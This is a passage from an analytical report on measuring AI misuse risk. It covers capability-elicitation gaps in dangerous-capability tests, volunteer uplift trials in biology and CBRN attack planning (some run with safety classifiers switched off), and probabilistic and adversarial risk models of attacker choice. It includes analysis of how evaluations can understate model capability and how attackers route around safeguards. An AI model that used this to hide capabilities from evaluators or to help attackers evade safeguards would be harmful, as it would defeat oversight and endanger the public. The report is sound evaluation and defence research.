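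In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss matched o3 or did worse, and the special training produced no gain clearly larger than chance. No model, including o3, completed any simulated network without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the specially trained model did not reach the High capability threshold in either area.

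Some of the methods Wallace and colleagues tried used extra test-time compute. Taking the majority answer from several copies of the model did not help in biology, and letting the model choose between several possible next steps helped little in cybersecurity. These methods differ from AISI's long runs, which helped later models most. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their agent software was simple and that more elaborate versions had improved results in other studies.

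They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. A series of open-weight releases could give everyone dangerous capabilities even if each release added little to the last.

### What narrows the gap, and at what cost

The simplest improvement is to report a capability curve, which shows the score at every token budget, instead of a single number. Testers can produce the curve without a separate run for each budget. They set a high token limit, record how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task, and read off the scores for all smaller budgets. If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the final score underestimates what the model can do. If the curve has flattened, the model may have reached the limit of its ability, or a time limit or poor handling of long records may be holding it back.

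The computing cost is manageable for short hacking exercises. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 exercises with five attempts at each, and at AISI's average of $10 per attempt, those 355 runs would cost about $3,550 per model. Longer tasks cost much more. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated networks, and one model used up to a billion in a test by the research organisation Epoch, in which models rebuild existing programs. AISI is trying to forecast the results of such long runs from cheaper ones and to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more tokens no longer enable a model to complete new tasks.

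A small fixed token budget is still useful for tracking progress over time. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit for this purpose, because changing it would make new models hard to compare with old ones. Someone deciding whether a model is dangerous should look instead at results from the largest budgets.

Training the model on the task itself worked best in the hidden-ability experiments, and it can take few resources where good examples exist. But testers need permission to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack, and they have to repeat the work for each dangerous skill.

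A written elicitation protocol lets others judge how hard the testers tried. Under AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot, fix obvious failures, try the known prompting methods and record what worked and what didn't. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It also adjusts its experiments for threat actors with different levels of technical ability, subject knowledge and access to computing power. Following such a protocol mostly takes staff time, much of it spent reading failed runs to see whether the model lacked the skill or the software was at fault, for example by cutting off the model's instructions.

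Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they adjust a prompt until it suits one set of questions, the score will overstate how well the model can do on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, about 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent kept untouched for the final measurement. The guidance is for automatically graded questions and leaves tests of agents to other documents. Dividing the questions is also harder when there are only a few tasks, as with AISI's six longest exercises.

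Independent teams can correct a developer's assessment of its own model. The trained gpt-oss mostly scored below o3 on OpenAI's biology tests, but it did about as well as o3 on average across four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Both results are correct, but a reader who had seen only OpenAI's tests would have thought the model somewhat weaker. Using a second team costs more and requires early access to the model, which the developer may be reluctant to give.

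Since no search is complete, a developer can also leave a safety margin and act before the measured score reaches its capability threshold. AISI's results suggest that the margin may need to be large. The increase from 2 hours to 14 is sevenfold, or nearly three doublings. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons at the small budget had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, testing the best models with the small budget would understate what they can do with the large one by about 13 months of progress. But with a wide margin, developers will sometimes restrict or delay models that were not dangerous.

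A margin also has to cover changes after the test, which is a reason to test again. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other. If AISI had tested only the first version, its published estimate would have been out of date within weeks or months. Retesting means paying for the long runs again, but much of the preparation can be reused if the first team kept its tasks private and wrote down what it did.

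## Trials in which volunteers stand in for attackers

Researchers can measure uplift directly in a randomised trial. They give volunteers the same task, randomly assign each one to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone, and compare the results. Random assignment should make the two groups similar on average in skill and patience, so researchers can attribute to the model any difference too large to be due to chance.

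The trial measures how well the model and its user perform together. A volunteer has to ask the right questions, tell right answers from wrong ones and carry out the advice. There is therefore an elicitation gap on the user's side too, between what a model can do and what a given person gets out of it. Professional evaluators try to get the most out of a model, but a trial with novices leaves this gap in place because an unskilled attacker would face it too. Such a trial helps estimate the chance of success per attempt, one of the four factors in the formula for expected harm. It can't show how many people would try, since the researchers choose the task and ask the volunteers to do it.

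Early trials were small. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared teams playing attackers who planned a biological attack with or without a language model. RAND, which published the study, concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. The study had only 15 teams and used models from summer 2023, according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and its result is now mostly of historical interest. Gupta and colleagues also list a 2025 Anthropic trial, with eight to ten people in each group, that reported 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4.

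### A laboratory trial with nine finishers

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work, held in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. The research organisation Active Site gave them an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using separate, harmless materials. Seventy-six could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

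The researchers chose completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome before the trial began. Four of the 77 volunteers with access to models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

That interval is wide. If the 6.6 per cent were exact, 66 of every 1,000 similar novices would finish without a model, and between about 16 and 172 would finish with one. The result is compatible with models cutting completion by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Two more finishers in the model group would have put that group ahead.

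The result is still some evidence against a large effect. An analyst might have started by giving equal probability to two possibilities, that models make no difference and that they double a novice's odds of finishing. Nine volunteers finished, four of them with models. That split is about 2.4 times as likely if models make no difference as it is if they double the odds, so the analyst's probability that they double the odds should fall from 0.5 to about 0.3.

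Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of volunteers to finish without models and 40.4 per cent with them, but far fewer did. In a separate survey, experts and practised forecasters expected 12 and 27 per cent. With so few finishers in the internet group, the researchers calculated that the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. They had aimed for a 90 per cent chance. To reach that for a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, they would have needed roughly 350 volunteers in each group, more than four times as many as they had, for up to 156 hours each.

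After the trial, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Given the statistical model's assumptions, the true value has a 95 per cent chance of lying in that range.) They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86 per cent. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but it makes an average gain of more than 2.6-fold unlikely for volunteers like these using those AI models.

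The ratio for a whole project can differ from the ratio for one task, however. If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would become almost 2.9 times as likely. The pooled estimate for the trial's own three core tasks was lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The models helped more clearly with the earlier stages. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the model group's successes came about six days sooner. The step-by-step analysis was exploratory, and it can't show whether people who got further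 would have finished if given another month.

The volunteers' records suggest why the models didn't help more. Volunteers sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent of them never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and those who used the models most did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often gave wrong answers in a task that required detailed genetic design, so volunteers with models ordered their first materials sooner but chose the right ones no more often. Hong and colleagues think that tests of models alone may overestimate how useful the models are to untrained novices, and that their own trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. They can't tell how much each effect contributes.

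### When the model does better without the novice

Computer-based tasks make the user's side of the gap easier to see, because the model can attempt them alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

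Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, so they were right about three and a half times as often. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the figure does not mean that success became 4.16 times as likely. The gain is large, but six of the eight sets depended on the same ten people.

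Novices with models also outscored specialists on three of the four sets that had a specialist score. The specialists could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90.

On most question sets, the best model alone beat the novices using models. Models alone scored 49 per cent on a test of molecular biology techniques, and novices with models scored 25. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 61 and 42. The two tied on a test about human pathogens. On Humanity's Last Exam the novices did better, with 28 per cent against 21 for the best model. However, some participants had found questions from that exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

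Novices in this study could often have scored higher by copying the model's answers. But 83 per cent tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more tended to do better. The novices were poor at judging whether an answer was right. When those with models said they were 100 per cent confident, they were right about 45 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues asked the models most of the written questions simply, without the heavier elicitation that raises scores, so the full gap may be larger. Part of it could close without a new model, as people learn when to trust an answer or as better software guides them. The result of an uplift trial with inexperienced users is therefore closer to a lower bound on how much a model can help people than to a fixed property of the model. However, deferring to the model works well only where the model is usually right, and in a laboratory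 a confident wrong answer could set work back by weeks.

About 90 per cent of the participants who used models gave no sign in their written comments that safeguards had hindered them. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that the safeguards barely hinder misuse. But an absence of complaints is weak evidence, and exam questions may look less suspicious than an attacker's requests.

### Plans and protocols on paper

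Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues describe, was much larger and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people to plan attacks and ended up with 527 usable red teams, their term for volunteers playing attackers. The trial used a model that Amazon had not yet released.

The eligibility rules determined what kind of attacker the volunteers represented. For three of the four domains, volunteers needed at least one college-level course in a relevant science but could not have a degree in it or equivalent experience. The nuclear domain had no minimum and a maximum of two courses in nuclear science. Gupta and colleagues argue that people below the minimum could not act on a model's advice, and that people above the maximum could already plan an attack without it. The second argument is open to doubt, since a trained scientist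 may still lack some of the skills an attack requires. Amazon's results don't apply to such scientists, who may be missing only the rungs of CSIS's ladder that a model can add.

In each domain the researchers divided the volunteers into three groups of 35 to 49 people. The first group planned with ordinary internet search on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The second group planned with internet search and then stopped. The third used the model from the start. With these groups the researchers could measure how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. But no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the second-day improvement may have come from the four extra hours.

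At least two technical experts and two experts on violent groups scored each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, amount to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met that standard, and the study's summary table lists it as slightly above the threshold. In the chemical domain, the model helped with the practical side of revised plans but not with the science. Biology gave the least cause for concern. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filters, and in repeat tests the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

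Such a strict rule makes false alarms less likely but a negative result less informative. A model that improved every plan by 9 per cent of the scale would not have met it, nor would a model that was very good at starting plans but useless for revising them. In at least one domain, the two effects were significant and went in opposite directions.

The experts also rated the model's instruction. In 19 to 69 per cent of the cases they sampled, depending on the domain, they judged it as good as teaching by a specialist with a doctorate. Yet the plans improved meaningfully in only one domain. Either the volunteers failed to use good advice, or internet search already gave them much of what they needed.

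The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found a much larger effect on a single scientific writing task. It compared non-experts who wrote a virology protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) using a leading model with non-experts who had only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The institute normally scores such tasks out of 10, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. It confirmed in a laboratory that a selection of the protocols would work.

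In Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, a news article, this became "almost five times more likely". That would be roughly true only if very few people succeeded without a model. The same odds ratio can describe quite different gains:

| Success with the internet alone | Success with a model, at an odds ratio of 4.7 | Times as likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
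| 2 per cent | 9 per cent | 4.4 |
| 10 per cent | 34 per cent | 3.4 |
| 40 per cent | 76 per cent | 1.9 |

Even at the low end of its interval, the protocol result is strong evidence that the models helped people write.

### Why the results differ

The age of the models may explain why RAND found nothing in 2023, but it can't explain the contrast between the laboratory trial and the computer-based one, because both used models from mid-2025. The two trials had several models in common, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.

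The kind of task probably matters more. A computer task ends when the volunteer submits the right answer, but in a laboratory someone also has to carry it out carefully by hand, with slow feedback. CSIS compares AISI's result with the laboratory trial and points out that AISI's result concerns writing a protocol, not producing anything. If writing the protocol is one of the easier steps, even a large improvement there adds little overall. The laboratory trial showed a similar pattern, with the model group ahead on nearly all the intermediate steps but not in completing the core tasks.

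The success rate without AI also limits how much uplift a trial can show. About 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate at most 1.8-fold. For Zhang and colleagues' novices, the rate without AI was about 5 per cent, so a much larger ratio was possible. If a task is so hard that hardly anyone finishes it, there are too few successes to compare. Comparing ratios from different trials is therefore a poor way to judge which model or subject is more dangerous.

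The advantage from using models also depends on what materials the comparison group has. In one of Zhang and colleagues' long tasks, everyone received the key scientific paper, and the advantage disappeared. Volunteers scored 58 per cent without models and 53 per cent with them. The researchers suspect that handing out the paper removed the need to search the literature, which models would have helped with. An attacker who already has the right document might likewise gain less than the average result suggests. However, this was only one task, and a faulty instruction affected part of its scoring.

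The volunteers also differed in experience and training. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience in testing models or writing prompts, while the laboratory volunteers got a four-hour introduction. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience with biology or AI changed how much the models helped with cell culture, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

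A laboratory trial with newer models could give a different result. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that make fewer of the errors that held their volunteers back, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Transformer also reported that AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. AISI has said it aims to publish more of that research. Nobody can compare that finding with the 5.2 and 6.6 per cent from Active Site's trial without success rates for people who worked with and without a model.

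### What volunteers cannot stand in for

Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that bias the measured uplift, and the biases don't all point in the same direction.

Volunteers work openly, so they can order materials, ask a model direct questions and leave records without fear of arrest. A real attacker might have to disguise requests to the model, buy supplies without attracting attention and give up a promising route because it looks suspicious. Working openly raises the measured uplift because volunteers can make full use of the model. Amazon's volunteers had to include evasion in their plans but did not have to carry it out.

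Supplying a laboratory also makes a model look more useful than it would be to someone without one. Hong and colleagues left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Suppose a model raises success from 5 to 10 per cent among people who have a laboratory, but only one person in ten could get one, with or without the model. Among everyone who tries, success rises from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The model still doubles the success rate, but the absolute gain is a tenth of the gain measured in the trial. If the model also helped people set up a laboratory, the trial would miss that benefit, which would bias the result towards understating the model's usefulness.

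Most trials also cut volunteers off from other people. Active Site blocked email and messaging, and volunteers could read discussion forums but not post questions. A real attacker might ask an acquaintance or recruit someone with the missing skill. A model probably seems more valuable to people who have no one else to ask, so this isolation raises measured uplift as well.

Assigning volunteers a motive probably reduces the measured benefit of having a model. Amazon gave each volunteer about a page describing the attacker's life, grievances and aims. Most of the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Neither arrangement gives people much reason to spend an evening learning how to get better answers from a model, and Active Site did not let its volunteers study outside the sessions. Low effort hurts both groups,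 but the volunteers with models leave more available help unused.

Time limits and differences in persistence can bias the result either way. None of these trials selected people for their willingness to continue through months of failure, as some attackers would. Suppose each try at a hard step succeeds 5 per cent of the time without a model and 10 per cent with one. A trial that allows one try would show a twofold uplift. Someone prepared to make 40 independent tries would succeed 87 per cent of the time without the model and 99 per cent with it. The model would save that person a great deal of time but hardly change the outcome, so a short trial would overstate the uplift. If nobody could manage the step without the model, however, the gain would grow from 10 percentage points after one try to 99 after 40, and a short trial would greatly understate it.

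Cell culture looks more like the first case, since many people managed it without AI and the model group mainly got there sooner. Only nine people finished the full set of core tasks, which is too few to tell. Amazon tried to correct for its six-hour planning sessions by reminding the expert graders that a real attacker might have weeks or months. It told them not to mark down a brief plan if it covered the necessary steps and they were fairly certain its author could have filled in the details. This allows for details a volunteer had no time to write down, but it doesn't account for what a determined person might have learned in those months.

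## Why the chance of an attack is hard to state as a probability

Model tests and volunteer trials help estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed. Expected harm also depends on how many people try and how often, which no laboratory can measure. Analysts of war and terrorism have argued for decades about whether and how these can be estimated.

### Capability against intent

FAS splits threat into intent and capability, an approach that dates to at least 1958, when the political scientist J. David Singer proposed multiplying estimates of the two. Analysts can count an army's tanks and photograph its airfields, but only a few people know what a government intends, and they may lie, disagree or not have decided yet.

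Intelligence analysts disagree about whether to plan against an adversary's capability or its intent. Those who favour capability argue that a new leader can change a country's intentions overnight, while building an army takes years. But judging by capability alone makes every well-armed state a threat. Britain has enough nuclear weapons to destroy American cities, but American planners are confident about its intent, so they don't treat it as an enemy. Misjudging intent can also be disastrous. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo suggests that the twentieth century might have looked very different if British leaders had understood the scope of Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s.

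The same dispute arose over bioterrorism. In 2006 the director of the US National Counterproliferation Center testified that the key questions for intelligence agencies were mostly about the intents and capabilities of actual adversaries, not about technology. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, quotes his warning that focusing on technology alone can lead people to imagine "nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality".

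Capability is an even poorer guide to who is dangerous with AI than with weapons. A state's weapons give some clue to its plans because it chose to pay for them, but access to a general-purpose AI model gives almost none, since a great many people use the same model for ordinary work. A developer who plans only around what the model can do is in effect assuming that somebody is willing to attempt each harm it could assist.

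### A method built for reactors

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to assign probabilities to terrorists' choices in its first bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in January 2006. Its contractor, Battelle, adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had used since the 1970s to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The method uses an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path by the harm at its end, then add the results.

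In the DHS version, the tree started with a terrorist group's decision to attack and branched at steps such as choosing a target and obtaining a biological agent. Dozens of experts supplied the probabilities, and the model ranked 28 agents by risk. At a briefing in August 2006, Richard Denning of Battelle described extending the method from reactors to terrorism as "in general straightforward", according to slides that DHS later released.

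The scientists at that briefing came to disagree. They belonged to a committee of the National Research Council, which DHS had asked to review the assessment. In its 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, the committee objected that the experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions in the way they would to natural disasters. Terrorists differ because they watch a country's defences and look for weak points. The committee therefore wanted the probability of an adversary's choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would enter what a group wants, what resources it has and what it can observe, then calculate what it would choose.

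Five committee members restated the case in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), arguing that the DHS method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look like an insignificant risk. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and airliners as its weapon, and multiplying those probabilities would have produced a tiny number. This argument is weaker than it looks, because any exact plan is improbable in advance and an event tree is supposed to add up the probabilities of all the plans.

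But a tree can still badly underestimate the chance of success when one plan is much better than the rest. Suppose a group has 100 possible plans, one of which would succeed 50 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent of the time. If experts think each plan is equally likely to be chosen, they will put the average chance of success at about 1.5 per cent. A group that knows the best plan and uses it will succeed 50 per cent of the time.

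The committee also found mathematical errors, and disease models that needed data nobody had. It advised against using the assessment until DHS had corrected these faults. It objected to how the assessment handled repeated attacks, because all of the assessment's assumptions would change after a first attack. The same objection applies to AI risk estimates that multiply by the number of attempts, since a first serious attack would probably change what developers allow and what the police look for. The committee still judged probability theory suited to the task and saw no need for an alternative.

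DHS commissioned a defence from the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. In papers DHS released, they conceded that attack probabilities are by far the hardest part of the calculation, but thought that experts could at least compare attacks. For example, an expert who can't give the probability of a radiological attack in the next ten years may still be confident that it is more likely than a nuclear one. They also suggested estimating attack probabilities under present defences and re-estimating them whenever those defences change. Fitting airliners with protection against shoulder-fired missiles, for instance, would discourage terrorists from using such missiles.

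They also polled seven leading specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that probabilistic methods and event trees were useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on these methods alone, but wanted to supplement them rather than replace them. The specialists were not necessarily familiar with the DHS assessment, so the poll supports the general approach more than DHS's use of it.

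Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three colleagues developed the defence in a 2010 journal article. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism and natural hazards do not differ fundamentally in this respect.

### What attackers know and analysts don't

Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox thought terrorism differs in this respect. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), they point out that attackers act on what they themselves know and can do research before they choose.

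In their main example, an attacker can afford one of two plans. Everyone believes that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan and cut its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the toll to 200,000 for both. The attacker wants only to succeed, so without further information he chooses B. But if he can find out beforehand that B would fail, he switches to A. The expected deaths under each defence are:

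| What the attacker can find out first | Defender concentrates on B | Defender splits the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, an attacker who learns that both plans would work picks A. The defender's best choice therefore depends on the attacker's opportunities for research, which the defender may know nothing about. Brown and Cox recommend a robust decision, the one whose worst case is least bad. Here that means splitting the budget, even though this results in 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker can learn nothing.

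When the attacker can research both plans, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 per cent, although Brown and Cox also say that the risk is then lowest because he calls off attacks that would have failed. He attacks less often, in 72 per cent of cases instead of every time, but every attack he goes ahead with succeeds. An AI model that helped people tell good plans from bad ones could likewise reduce the number of attempts and still increase the number of successes.

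Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine experts ranking five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the list might avoid the top two because defenders will be ready for them, avoid the bottom two because they probably won't work, and choose the one in the middle. Another attacker, who doesn't know what works, might pick whichever attack the experts think is most likely to succeed, which would make even a random ranking accurate. AI developers face a similar problem when they publish what their models can do in dangerous fields.

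Records of past attacks can mislead in a different way if they mix attackers of different skill. Brown and Cox give these invented figures:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46 per cent) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11 per cent) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50 per cent) | 10 of 11 (91 per cent) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5 per cent) | 100 of 1,000 (10 per cent) |

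Attack B works better than attack A for both groups, and its overall success rate is lower only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. An analyst who sees only the totals will conclude that attack A is the greater danger and defend against it. If the new defences push attackers from A to B, the success rate of each group will roughly double. Analysts could make the same mistake with any data on AI misuse that combine skilled and unskilled users.

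Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their logic is right, but their examples show only that the standard method can mislead, not how often it does.

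### Deriving the attacker's choice

The committee wanted analysts to calculate attack probabilities instead of asking experts for them. One way to do that is adversarial risk analysis, which *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) presents as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory, the mathematical study of how opponents choose when each one's result depends on the other's choice. Standard game theory assumes a lot of shared knowledge about both sides' aims and beliefs. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (2009), a set of slides by the same researchers, calls these assumptions strict and unrealistic. Adversarial risk analysis advises only one side and allows that side to be unsure about the other.

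The defender begins by looking at the decision from the attacker's position. She lists the attacks open to him and the possible outcomes, then asks how much he values each outcome and how likely he thinks it is. If he makes the choice that seems best to him, then for a given defence d he picks the attack a with the highest value of

Σ u(d, a, s) × p(s | d, a), summed over the outcomes s

Here u is the value the attacker places on an outcome, and p is the probability he gives it. If the defender knew both, she could predict his choice exactly.

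The defender doesn't know the attacker's aims or beliefs, so she gives each a probability distribution that covers what she considers plausible. From these distributions she calculates how likely it is that he would prefer each attack, and she uses the result as her probability for that attack. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes this calculation for attacks by an organisation's own staff.

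A computer can do this by simulation, as *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) proposes for cyberattacks. The computer draws one set of aims and beliefs for the attacker at random, works out the best attack for someone who holds them, and repeats the process thousands of times. If one attack is best in 12 per cent of the draws, the defender gives it a probability of 12 per cent. She runs the simulation for each defence she is considering, because the attacker may choose differently against each one, and picks the defence with the best expected result.

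The calculation gets harder when the attacker can't see the defence. The defender then has to estimate what the attacker believes about it, which may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender believes about him, and so on without end. In *Adversarial risk analysis*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2022) include the opponent's type of strategic reasoning as one of the things an analyst must have beliefs about. In practice, the defender has to decide how many of these steps the attacker reasons through and stop there.

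### A safeguard on one route of two

The chance of a successful attack depends on which route the attacker chooses, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker can use either a route that relies on an AI model, with a 0.3 chance of success, or another route with a 0.2 chance. The developer then adds a safeguard that cuts the first chance to 0.1. In a risk model with fixed attack probabilities, the attacker stays on the AI route, so the predicted chance of a successful attack falls from 0.3 to 0.1. But an attacker who knows about the safeguard will switch routes, so the chance falls only to 0.2.

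The safeguard has nevertheless removed all the marginal risk from this attacker. Without the AI model, his chance of success would have been 0.2, so the model had added only the 0.1 that the safeguard removed. A perfect safeguard would not reduce his chance further, but it would help against someone who can try both routes. If the two attempts are independent, that attacker's chance of at least one success falls from 0.44 to 0.28 with the current safeguard, and would fall to 0.2 with a perfect one.

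Attackers may also give up. Suppose each has a minimum chance of success below which he won't try, because of the effort involved and the risk of arrest. The developer doesn't know this minimum and treats every value between 0 and 0.4 as equally likely. Before the safeguard, the better route has a 0.3 chance of success, which is enough for 75 per cent of possible attackers. Afterwards the better route has a 0.2 chance, which is enough for 50 per cent. The chance of a successful attack therefore falls from 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.225, to 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The developer calculated the 75 and 50 per cent from these assumptions, so he didn't need to ask an expert how likely an attack was.

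The result depends heavily on the range the developer chose:

| Attacker's minimum chance of success | Before the safeguard | After it | Prediction with fixed attack probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between 0 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Between 0 and 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |

Fixed probabilities overstate the safeguard's effect on determined attackers and understate its effect on cautious ones. The chance of a successful attack also depends on what attackers believe. If a fifth of those in the middle row had never heard of the safeguard, they would keep using the weakened AI route, and that chance would be slightly lower, at 0.095.

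The developer can't use adversarial risk analysis to find out which row is right. The method replaces a guess about the probability of an attack with guesses about what attackers want and believe. This is an improvement because investigators can look for evidence on whether people of a certain kind tend to switch methods or give up, while hardly any evidence bears directly on the chance of an attack next year. The analyst can also miss routes she hasn't thought of, and she has to model attackers who act out of habit or by mistake differently, because they don't carefully choose the option that best serves their aims.

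### A rough number or none

Brown and Cox prefer not to use expert estimates of attack probabilities. They cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that experts predict the actions of other nations, combatants and political leaders slightly worse than random guessing would. They also quote an evaluation of a US military system for predicting political crises, which had a target of 80 per cent accuracy. Simple models that mostly repeated the previous period's result came close to that target, but such models miss every new conflict. Likewise, anyone who predicts each year that there will be no catastrophic attack using AI will be right until the year one happens.

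This is a good reason to distrust a single confident figure, but people who refuse to give a probability still have to make decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would reduce the damage from an attack from $1 billion to $500 million. It pays for itself if the chance of such an attack is above 2 per cent a year. A developer who rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody has stated a probability. The developer doesn't need a precise estimate. A range of 5 to 20 per cent is enough to justify the safeguard because all of it is above 2 per cent, but a range of 0.1 to 10 per cent would leave the question open.

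A robust decision doesn't avoid the problem completely either, because someone has to choose which possibilities to guard against, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If the list includes every attack anyone can imagine, the most extreme one will determine the decision. FAS wants policymakers to make their assumptions about AI explicit enough to test, debate and update. A stated range of probabilities makes those assumptions clearer than a list of worst cases chosen by unstated judgement.

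The case for giving rough numbers is therefore stronger than the case for giving none, provided that analysts give a range for each number and specify the kind of attacker and the defences they have in mind. The weak point in that case is the promise to revise the numbers, because years without an attack provide little evidence for revising them. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at 1 per cent a year and another at 3 per cent, and an observer thinks them equally likely to be right. After ten years without an attack, the observer should favour the first analyst by only 55 to 45. To learn faster, analysts have to study failed attacks and abandoned plans.

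## What past attackers show about skill, resources and intent

Researchers have most closely examined the failure of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that worked for years on biological weapons and, as far as anyone knows, never hurt a person with one. Shoko Asahara founded it as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and it had about 10,000 followers in Japan by 1995, when its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. Japanese investigators had apparently never asked these people much about the biological work, since it had produced no casualties. Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of the study, assesses the interview findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

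### Money, scientists and repeated failure

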